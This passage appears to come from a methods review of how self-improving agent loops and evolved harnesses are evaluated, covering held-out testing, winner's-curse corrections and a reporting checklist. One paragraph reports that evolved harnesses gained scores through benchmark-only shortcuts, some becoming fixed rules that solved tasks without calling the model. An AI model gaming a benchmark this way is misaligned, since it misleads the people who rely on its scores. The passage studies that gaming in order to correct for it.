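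One argument for harness evolution is that a better harness can be reused, whereas sampling needs five attempts on every new task. To test this, the researchers evolved a harness on 45 tasks, used another 10 to choose the best version, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after evolution, though a test with 34 tasks could miss a gain of a few points.

Other held-out results are also discouraging. *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (2026) compares several methods, and two of them ended below the starting harness in half of their 24 comparisons. The method with the smallest budget did best or tied for best in most comparisons, while one of those two used 24 times that budget.

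A harness can also raise scores by using more computing on each answer. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Harness-Delta Attribution* by giving the starting harness the same computing budget per task as the evolved one. They also disabled any shortcuts they found that worked only on the benchmark. In the 21 experiments with a statistically significant gain, shortcuts accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computing for 14%. In a simulated household, some harnesses had become fixed rules that solved every task without calling the model.

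About a third of the gain remained after accounting for shortcuts and extra computing, and much of this remainder came from SWE-bench Verified. The remainder is only an upper limit on real improvement. In three of the SWE-bench experiments, neither shortcuts nor extra computing explained any of the gain, yet in two of them the evolved harness did worse than the original on held-out tasks. A loop that beats the control on its selection set therefore still needs to be tested on held-out tasks.

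### Does the scientific method help an agent?

Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, describes a loop based on the scientific method, in which an agent writes a hypothesis, predicts a score, writes a program, tests it and explains any difference from the prediction. The task was to find short patterns in DNA where proteins attach. The loop produced a program that scored 0.842 on 132 datasets, compared with 0.803 for a standard tool and 0.5 for guessing.

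Smith then registered a plan to find out why the loop had worked. Ten versions of the loop, each with different parts removed or changed, did ten runs of at least 15 scored programs. As a control, the same model wrote 114 programs in single attempts from the full loop's prompt, and 88 from a prompt without the scientific steps.

| Version of the loop | Average best score after 15 programs | Expected best of 15 independent programs from the same prompt |
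|---|---|---|
| Full scientific method | 0.794 | 0.846 |
| No scientific steps | 0.846 | 0.846 |
| Minimal prompt that includes the last attempt | 0.890 | Not measured |

The full loop scored well below independent sampling and used about 111 million tokens (pieces of text) per run, compared with about 15 million for 15 single attempts. Without the scientific steps, the loop did exactly as well as sampling. Seven of the ten versions did not beat the pool of 88 programs, and only the minimal loop clearly beat both pools.

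The minimal loop's prompt alone is unlikely to explain its lead. The loop's reported gain implies that its runs started at about 0.775, close to the average single program in the two pools (0.764 and 0.780). Smith collected no independent programs written from that prompt, however, so it remains a possible explanation. The minimal loop also used fewer tokens per program than the single attempts did.

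The lead disappeared on 53 held-out datasets, where the best program from the minimal loop scored 0.874, the best from any version of the loop 0.877, and the best independent program 0.876. These are the highest held-out scores among many programs, so they show what each method could produce. A user choosing by selection score might have picked a worse program. In one run, the held-out score rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699 as the selection score kept improving.

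Smith concludes that automated research consists of sampling, selection and remixing. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one task and one model, GLM-4.7, which was far from the strongest available. The results give good support to the narrower finding that, on this task, making the agent act like a scientist cost more and helped less than sampling the model again.

### When feedback should help

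Suppose a solution takes four steps, and the model has a 1 in 10 chance of getting each one right. Independent sampling has to get all four right in the same attempt, which takes 10,000 attempts on average. A loop that can check each step and keep the correct ones needs about ten attempts per step, or 40 in total. If the solution takes only one step, both methods need about ten attempts.

This assumes a reliable check on partial progress. If the check doesn't separate good steps from bad ones, the loop may build on a mistake, whereas independent attempts each start afresh. Feedback should therefore help most on long problems where the agent can measure its progress.

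Wang and colleagues found that when the agent could see test results, revising the last attempt solved 87.1% of tasks, 5 points more than independent attempts, and revision was ahead with all three models. Without test results, revision was 3 points behind. The feedback was useful when it came from outside the model and was applied to the task itself.

#### Games

Wang and colleagues found a much larger benefit in ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. The score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how efficiently it plays compared with people. Two agents had 2,000 actions each. One refined its play with a fixed harness, while the other could also rewrite its memory, skills and tools.

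Rewriting the harness raised the average score over 25 games from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra. The rewriting agent did better on 19 games with the first model and 18 with the second, so a few lucky games can't explain the difference. The agents' changes included tools for comparing successive screens and marking routes. Letting the agent rewrite only its memory raised the averages less, to 59.3 and 25.9.

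The gains were smaller on five longer games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4.

These are strong results for improving a harness during a task, but they don't directly measure how much feedback helps compared with independent sampling, because the agent with the fixed harness also learned from its earlier play. The study has no control that splits the 2,000 actions among several fresh attempts and keeps the best. Such a control would probably do badly in games that take a long time to understand.

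#### Formal proofs

The proof language Lean provides this kind of feedback because it reports an error whenever a step fails. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, used it to attempt 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Their full system shared partial proofs among ten agents, ranked them by promise, and could use AlphaProof to fill gaps. It solved nine of the 353 problems.

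They then gave those nine problems to a basic system, in which each agent worked alone with error messages from Lean, and it solved all nine. The full system was two to five times cheaper on two of the harder problems, numbers 125 and 138, but about half as cost-efficient on the others. The choice of problems favoured the full system, because a problem that only the basic system could solve would not have been included.

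Each agent in the basic system still learns from Lean's error messages, so the system isn't a pure sampling control. The comparison shows that coordinating the agents added little on most of these problems. It isn't evidence against feedback from Lean, which Tsoukalas and colleagues credit in part for the basic system's success.

*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on how much an agent should use that feedback before starting again. The team built another simple system and ran it with the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. On five of the Erdős problems, one long attempt by this system succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average cost of $121. Three attempts by the basic system succeeded 75.4% of the time for $191, and the full system succeeded 76% of the time for $317.

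Those costs cover only successful searches. Including failures raises the cost of h1's long attempt to $138, while reaching at least the same success rate with three shorter h1 attempts costs $202. This is the cleanest comparison of the two strategies because the model and tools are the same, and here continuing was cheaper than starting over. Moalla and colleagues left out problem 125 because all 16 of h1's attempts at it failed, so it had no cost per success. The full system can solve that problem, so leaving it out of the five-problem average favors h1.

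### Larger budgets and missing controls

The best of 20 independent attempts is better on average than the best of 10, so a loop's rising scores are evidence that feedback helps only if they rise faster than scores from sampling. *Evo-Bench* (2026) offers some support for a common reply to results like those of Gideoni and colleagues, that loops need more time to show a benefit. Scores rose steadily for both models tested when the budget for harness evolution doubled from 24 to 48 hours, but the experiment didn't measure how much sampling would have gained from the same increase. In the h1 experiments, repeated attempts eventually reached higher success rates than a single long attempt as the budget grew.

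Many loops that beat their own controls have not been compared with random sampling at the same cost. The Darwin Gödel Machine outscored versions without self-improvement or without an archive, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that both components were essential. But both controls could still build on earlier changes, so neither shows how well sampling alone would have done. A sampling control would have the starting agent write separate modifications of itself, without combining them, until their total cost matched the full loop's. If the best of those agents scored far below the loop's agent on tasks that nobody had used for selection, that would be good evidence that the loop gained something by building on its own work.

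## Correcting and reporting the gain

The most reliable way to correct a loop's reported gain is to score the starting and final versions on items that nobody has used for any choice. This takes little compute compared with most loops, and it works however many versions the researchers tried. The other remedies mostly make that comparison more precise, keep people from spoiling it, or replace it when no unused items are left.

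### Before the run: a dated plan

The developers should write down what they will measure, how many runs they will do and when each run will stop. They should define the outcome measure in enough detail that two people would calculate the same number from the same logs. The definition should cover which items count, how to score a timeout, and whether the result is for the version the loop returns or an earlier checkpoint.

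More runs let the developers measure the loop's average gain more precisely. If the gain varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the 95% confidence interval around the average is about ±7.5 points with three runs, ±3.7 with five and ±2.1 with ten. A team that expects a gain of 5 points and can do only three runs should know beforehand that the result will probably be inconclusive.

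The stopping rule should cover the number of runs as well as the length of each. When Hu and Tang restarted their loops from a competent instruction, the four seeds they had planned showed no clear advantage in held-out gain for the larger selection set (p = 0.31 on both tasks). They added four more seeds, and the combined result had a p-value of 0.04. But they chose to add seeds after seeing the first four, and they chose the direction of the test and the weight of each batch after seeing all eight. They therefore label the combined result exploratory and also report the two batches separately.

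Researchers can change a plan if they list the changes. In Hu and Tang's main study, a memory failure stalled one run, and they reran it from scratch. They also used a simpler test than planned for two comparisons, but they report the p-values from both tests, and the conclusions are the same. A plan offers little protection if it is vague or undated, and it can't fix a measure that was wrong from the start.

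### During the run: full logs and a second look at the leaders

The logs should include pilots, crashes and abandoned runs, because auditors need them and papers usually leave them out. The agent in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* keeps one log of completed experiments and another of every attempt, including invalid proposals and failures. Before each experiment, it must also write down a numerical result that would count against its idea. Developers should also save each version's answer to each item, because most of the calculations below can't be done from total scores alone.

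An *evaluation cascade* scores every candidate on a few items, then re-scores the leaders on more. Gideoni and colleagues recommend this for scaffolds, whose scores are very noisy. To reduce the standard deviation of a score on the 2025 AIME questions to half a point, they would have to ask each question more than 60 times, at over 20 times the usual cost. They estimate that re-scoring only the top 20% of scaffolds costs half as much as giving every scaffold the longer test.

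Before the researchers added a cascade, every automated method picked something worse than a simple majority vote. With the cascade, independent sampling found a scaffold about as good as a majority vote over ten answers. The researchers also started ranking the leaders by the probability that one run of a scaffold beats one run of each rival, so the cascade may not explain all of the improvement.

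The winner of a cascade still has an inflated score. Suppose 40 equally good candidates have a true accuracy of 60%, and their errors are independent. On 60 items, the best score is about 14 points too high on average. If the loop re-scores the top eight on 240 new items and ranks them by the new scores alone, the winner's new score is about 4.5 points too high. The two rounds take 4,320 scored answers, compared with 12,000 for testing all 40 on 300 items.

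A cascade can also discard a good candidate that scored poorly by chance in the first stage. Asking the same questions again reduces only the noise in the answers. Gideoni and colleagues recommend final tests with the equivalent of at least 300 questions, which for AIME means asking 30 questions ten times. This measures performance on those 30 questions precisely, but performance on similar questions much less precisely.

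### Stricter rules for accepting changes

A loop can also require stronger evidence before it replaces the incumbent. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a betting rule that uses only the items that exactly one of the two versions gets right. The rule starts with a wealth of 1 and bets half its current wealth on the candidate at each of these items, so the wealth grows by half when the candidate is right and halves when the incumbent is right. The loop accepts the candidate if the wealth reaches 20.

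If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are fair at best, and the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20. This holds however long the test runs, so the loop can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Statisticians call such a test *anytime-valid*.

ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models, with a separate language model suggesting edits to their prompts. When no real improvement was available, the usual rule of keeping any change that scored higher accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, while PACE accepted fewer than one. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of items did about as well as PACE, so most of the benefit came from requiring real evidence of any kind. When ZayxShawn planted one large improvement among the possible edits, PACE found it with about 18% fewer evaluations than the usual rule.

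PACE misses small gains. A candidate needs at least eight wins to reach the threshold of 20, and more if there are any losses. On the 40 items used in these experiments, it must therefore at some point be ahead by at least eight items, or 20 points. A change that really adds 5 points would almost never pass.

Its guarantee applies only to each candidate separately, so a loop that tests 200 useless candidates could accept ten of them on average. Hu and Tang point out that it also requires fresh items and a candidate chosen before the test. Most loops reuse their items, and many test only the best of several candidates. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes a gate that counts each modification against a fixed error budget. This addresses the problem of testing many candidates, but not the need for fresh items or for a candidate chosen before the test.

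Over whole runs, Hu and Tang compared several stricter rules with keeping the top scorer. One rule uses McNemar's test to check for a significant difference on the items where two versions disagree. "Select, then confirm" picks a winner on half the items and checks it on the other half. Their calibrated rule uses an earlier pilot run to estimate how often proposed changes help. The table shows results on TREC with 16 selection items and eight runs per rule.

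| Rule | Changes accepted, 1.5B model | Held-out gain, 1.5B model | Changes accepted, 7B model | Held-out gain, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the top scorer | 22 | 13.7 points | 19 | 14.0 points |
| Select, then confirm | 10 | 15.8 points | 10 | 7.6 points |
| Calibrated rule | 12 | 12.4 points | 15 | 11.5 points |
| McNemar's test | 2 | 6.3 points | 1 | 1.8 points |

Across all four settings, the calibrated rule did 2.1 points worse than keeping the top scorer (p = 0.06), and select-then-confirm did 1.6 points worse. The study could reliably detect only improvements of about 3 points or more from the calibrated rule, so it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

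The calibrated rule had looked better when Hu and Tang tested single decisions on 16 fresh items. Keeping the top scorer lowered accuracy by 0.47 points on average, and the calibrated rule did 0.77 points better. But a rule that rejects more bad changes also rejects good ones, and the missed improvements add up over a whole run. If a loop reuses items, lock-in may already make it reject enough changes.

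Reporting gains honestly and finding better agents are separate aims. A loop that keeps every apparent improvement can still produce a good agent, and a separate test can measure how good it is. A loop that is very strict about which changes it keeps may record its results accurately but hardly improve the agent.

### After the run: new seeds for the finalists

When a score depends on a training seed, the developers should retrain the best configurations from new seeds and report the average. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* applies this to controllers for simulated spacecraft. After the agent's search ends, a program retrains the best few configurations on ten new seeds. The program accepts a result if the average beats a baseline by at least two standard deviations of the baseline's seed noise and every seed meets the safety requirements.

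On a docking task where lower scores are better, the best single run scored 0.33. Its configuration averaged 0.61 on fresh seeds, while another configuration averaged 0.38 and became the official result. Both averages were far better than the baseline's 8.45, so retesting confirmed the gain but changed which configuration won. The same thing happened on a simpler rendezvous task.

The program then undoes the agent's edits one at a time to see which ones mattered, but its measure of noise was too coarse. On the rendezvous task, the average distance from the target fell from 4.04 metres to 0.101. The program treated an edit as having no effect if undoing it changed the distance by less than 0.13 metres, half the baseline's standard deviation. An edit could have halved the final error and been judged to have no effect. When the program undid four such edits together, the error nearly doubled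 to 0.192 metres. The final configuration varied by only 0.007 metres between seeds, so developers should measure noise at the final version as well as at the start.

Testing a configuration with new seeds can show that it works reliably, but not that the agent would find it again. The researchers ran the agent's search only once on each task and acknowledge that they don't know how much another search would differ.

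### After the run: untouched items for the start and the finish

Hu and Tang tested how well a small audit corrects a loop's reported gain. They scored two instructions, the starting one and the one reached after 19 rounds, on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. This took 128 extra answers, a tenth of the 1,280 that a loop with 16 selection items nominally uses to score candidates. The table compares the audit with the loop's own figure and with shrinkage, a correction explained below. The typical error is the root-mean-square difference, in points, from the gain on 300 other held-out items.

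| Estimate of the gain | Average bias, 16 selection items | Typical error, 16 selection items | Average bias, 256 selection items | Typical error, 256 selection items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's own scores | +10.8 | 15.5 | +1.8 | 4.7 |
| Shrinkage | +0.7 | 10.7 | −1.4 | 5.3 |
| Audit with 64 fresh items | 0.0 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 6.7 |
| Audit with 128 fresh items | −0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 5.1 |

In the loops with 16 selection items, the audit removed the average bias and cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. But the average real gain was only 6.2 points, so a single audit often couldn't distinguish a useful loop from a useless one. In the loops with 256 selection items, the audit was less accurate than the loop's own scores, because using only 64 items added more error through noise than the audit removed by correcting bias. Audits still have an advantage for a field as a whole, because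 averaging over many studies reduces noise but not bias.

The number of items an audit needs depends on how often exactly one of the two versions is right. If this happens on a share q of the items, the standard error of a small gain is about √(q/n) with n items. When q is 20%, the standard error is 5.6 percentage points with 64 items, 2.2 with 400 and 1.4 with 1,000. An audit should therefore have several hundred items if the expected gain is a few points.

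Developers should also check that the items are new. Hu and Tang separated their items by identification number, then found 12 questions in the TREC held-out set whose exact text also appeared in the pool used for selection and feedback. Removing them barely changed the results.

Finally, the developers should repeat the whole loop and score every run's final version on the same held-out items. The average gain estimates how much another run would improve, and the individual results show how much the gain depends on luck. This remedy takes the most resources, but it is the only one that gives direct evidence that the loop works reliably.

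### Statistical corrections

Statistical corrections can help when researchers made many comparisons or have no fresh items left. Most need a complete record of what they tried.

#### Several significance tests

Suppose a team tests its loop on five tasks and gets the p-values below. Holm's method compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next smallest with 0.05/4, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. This limits the chance of any false success to at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. The Benjamini–Hochberg method compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/5, the next smallest with 0.05 × 2/5, and so on. It accepts the largest p-value within its limit and every smaller one.

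| p-value | Holm's limit | Success under Holm? | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Success under Benjamini–Hochberg? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes | 0.010 | Yes |
| 0.011 | 0.0125 | Yes | 0.020 | Yes |
| 0.020 | 0.0167 | No | 0.030 | Yes |
| 0.035 | 0.025 | No | 0.040 | Yes |
| 0.300 | 0.050 | No | 0.050 | No |

Benjamini–Hochberg finds more successes than Holm because it uses a less strict error criterion. It keeps the expected share of false successes among all reported ones at or below 5%, provided the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction. This suits a long list of leads for further testing, but Holm is the better choice when a paper's conclusion depends on every claimed success.

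Neither correction works if the team leaves out tests. A team that made 20 comparisons but lists only five uses significance thresholds that are too lenient. If the team chose its analysis after seeing the data (forking paths), it may have no other p-values to list.

ZayxShawn argues that fixed corrections don't suit open-ended loops because the number of tests must be known in advance. A developer can avoid needing that number by allowing the first test an error rate of 2.5% and halving the rate for each later test, which keeps the total below 5%. But the tenth test would then need a p-value below 0.00005, so a long run would soon reject almost every claimed improvement.

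#### The score of a selected winner

*Shrinkage* reduces the winner's measured lead over the average candidate to the share that is probably real. A loop can estimate that share from its own logs, without extra data, by comparing the spread of the candidates' scores with the noise in them. In Hu and Tang's loops with 16 selection items, shrinkage removed nearly all the bias on average but left errors of −8.5 to +5.8 points in individual settings. It can't detect an error that all the candidates share, such as luck they inherit from the incumbent.

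*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) takes another approach, estimating the winner's true gain given that its score had to beat the others. Suppose the winner's measured gain is 10 points with a standard error of 4, and the candidates' errors are independent. If the runner-up gained 8 points, the corrected estimate is about 5.7, because the winner probably needed luck to come first. If the runner-up gained only 2 points, the estimate is 9.9. The confidence interval can become very wide when the top scores are close. The method also needs every candidate's score and a good estimate of the noise in those scores.

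Sometimes a reader only wants to know which system is best. *The Leaderboard Lottery* finds that the top model in simulated rankings was truly the best only 0 to 58% of the time, depending on the benchmark. It recommends publishing a set of plausible winners instead of a single winner.

#### Protecting a held-out set that people want to reuse

Dwork and colleagues' *reusable holdout* (2015) puts a program between the developers and the held-out items. When the developers submit a version, the program compares its scores on the selection items and the held-out items. If the scores are close, the program returns the selection score, so the developers learn almost nothing new about the held-out items. Otherwise it returns the held-out score with random noise added. The held-out set stays usable for many more queries than it would if developers saw every held-out score, though not indefinitely.

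Blum and Hardt's *Ladder* (2015) does something similar for leaderboards. It shows a new score only if the entry beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. Both methods let people choose each version in response to earlier results, without listing the versions in advance. They need a fairly large held-out set, and the protection ends if anyone looks at that set directly.

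#### Testing the choice as well as the winner

SIREN, which Zhang and colleagues propose in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, starts after a search has ended. The developers freeze a shortlist of versions and set aside a new pool of items. SIREN splits the pool in half many times. Each time, it uses one half to weight the versions, giving more weight to those with better scores, and the other half to calculate their weighted average score. It then averages the results over the splits and estimates the uncertainty by randomly reweighting the items.

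Zhang and colleagues use gradual weights because picking a single winner makes the intervals unreliable when versions are nearly tied. In a simulation, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 89.8% of the time with a single winner and 93.7 to 96.0% of the time with gradual weights.

The weights are also a problem because, with the setting used in the main experiments, a version that scores 40% gets only about 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 30%. The result is therefore close to a plain average of the shortlist, but most developers want to know how well the version they will use performs.

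In the mathematics experiments with random search, the reported bias was 3.1 points, the amount by which the winner's score on the full pool exceeded SIREN's target. Picking a winner on one half of the pool and testing it on the other, repeated over ten splits, gave a result 2.3 points above the target. That procedure has no winner's curse, so most of the 3.1 points seems to be a real advantage of the winner over the shortlist. In the other experiments, less of the difference was real.

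SIREN also treats the search as finished and fixed. It says nothing about what another search would find.

| Method | Does it need the number of tries? | Does it survive forking paths? |
|---|---|---|
| Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg | Yes, with a p-value for each | No |
| Shrinkage | It needs the scores of all candidates in each round | No |
| Inference on winners | It needs the scores of all competitors | No |
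| Reusable holdout and Ladder | Not in advance, but there is a limit on total use | Only for choices made without other access to the held-out items |
| PACE | Not for one candidate's guarantee, but more candidates mean more false acceptances | No |
| SIREN | Only the size of the frozen shortlist | Yes, for choices made before anyone scores the new pool |
| One test on fresh items | No | Yes, for choices made before the test |

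Even a fresh test can't protect against choices that people make after seeing its results, such as dropping the foreign invoices.

### A complete example

The invoice developers start again with 60 selection invoices. They run the loop five times with the same invoices and starting instructions, and each run tries 40 candidates. The starting instructions score 60%. The best run ends at 80%, so the headline gain is 20 points.

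The first step is to calculate how large a gain 200 useless candidates would appear to produce. At an accuracy of 60%, a score on 60 invoices has a standard deviation of 6.3 points, and the expected maximum of 200 standard normal draws is 2.75. If the errors were independent, the best candidate would appear to gain about 17 points. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, it would appear to gain about 12. At the same correlation, a single run of 40 useless candidates would show a gain of about 10 points, so picking the best of five runs adds between 2 and 3 more.

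These 12 points are a reason for caution, but they are too uncertain to subtract from the gain, because the correlation is a guess and real differences among the candidates would change the calculation. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) studies how correlated prompts affect such estimates and offers a correction. The developers can measure the gain directly on their 400 untouched invoices.

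On those invoices, the starting instructions get 244 right (61%) and the published version 272 (68%). It corrects 60 of the starting instructions' mistakes and makes 32 new ones, for a net gain of 28 invoices, or 7 points. The standard error is √(60 + 32 − 28²/400)/400, or 2.4 points, so the 95% confidence interval is 2.4 to 11.6 points. The gain is probably real, but the headline figure overstated it by 13 points.

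They then score the other four final versions on the same 400 invoices.

| Run | Gain on the 60 selection invoices | Gain on the 400 untouched invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (published) | 20.0 points | 7.0 points |
| 2 | 15.0 points | 5.5 points |
| 3 | 16.7 points | 1.5 points |
| 4 | 11.7 points | 4.0 points |
| 5 | 13.3 points | 3.0 points |
| Average | 15.3 points | 4.2 points |

The runs gained 4.2 points on average, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 6.9 based on the spread between runs. This interval treats the 400 invoices as fixed. Allowing for a different sample of invoices would widen it, perhaps to include zero. Intervals that ignore a shared source of error are often too narrow. For example, Roth found that the usual 95% intervals from cross-validation, which treat overlapping tests as independent, contained the true value only 55% of the time.

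Run 3 had the second-highest selection score and the smallest real gain, so selection scores were a poor guide among the other runs. The developers can't tell from one batch whether picking the top run of five usually helps. They could publish this:

> We ran the loop five times and chose the version with the highest selection score. It gained 7.0 points on 400 untouched invoices (95% interval 2.4 to 11.6). The average gain over all five runs was 4.2 points.

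The five searches used 12,000 scored answers. Testing the starting version and all five final versions on the untouched invoices used another 2,400. Testing only the starting version and the published version would have used 800.

### When there is money for only one run

Some loops cost tens of thousands of dollars per run, so asking for five runs would exclude most academic groups. That expense is a good reason to accept a paper with a single run but not an inflated score, because testing the first and last versions on new items usually costs much less than the search. This would have been true for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

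Developers can also split their budget into several short runs instead of one long one. In some of Hu and Tang's loops, nearly all the gain came in the first round. Five runs of four rounds would have used about as much compute as one run of twenty, and would have shown both the gain and its spread. This works less well when later rounds matter, as they did for the smaller Qwen2.5 models. A team can then estimate the spread by repeating the full loop with a cheaper model, although the spread may differ for the expensive one.

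If no new items exist, the developers can use saved answers to pick a winner on half of the selection items and score it on the other half, repeating this over many random splits without calling the model again. This corrects only for luck in the final choice. The loop used all of the items to decide which versions to build on, so luck from those earlier decisions remains in both halves.

The spread between runs cannot be calculated from one run. A paper that reports a single run should therefore claim only that this run produced a better agent, not how often the loop would do so. It should also say whether the run was the only one started.

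### Reporting checklist

The right-hand column shows how the invoice developers might fill it in.

| What to report | Invoice example |
|---|---|
| The claim, and whether it concerns an output or the loop | The published instructions beat the original; the loop helps on average, with less certainty |
| The date of the plan and every departure from it | Written the day before the first run; no departures |
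| Runs started, finished and abandoned, including pilots | Five started and finished; no pilots |
| Candidates per run, selection items, and whether the loop reused them | 40 candidates; 60 invoices, reused in every round and run |
| Who chose the published version, and how | The developers, by highest selection score |
| Selection scores of the start and the finish | 60% and 80% |
| Held-out scores of the start and the finish, with the number of items and an interval for the gain | 61% and 68% on 400 invoices; gain of 7.0 points (2.4 to 11.6) |
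| Earlier uses of the held-out items, and a check for duplicates | Never used before; no duplicates found |
| The held-out gain of every run, and the average | 7.0, 5.5, 1.5, 4.0 and 3.0; average 4.2 |
| All other tasks, measures and comparisons tried, with any correction | None |
| A comparison with independent sampling at the same cost | Not done, so no claim that the loop's feedback helped |
| Total cost, including failed runs and human work | 14,400 scored answers; six hours of staff time |
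| Where to find the logs and the result for each item | Published with the code, for all five runs |
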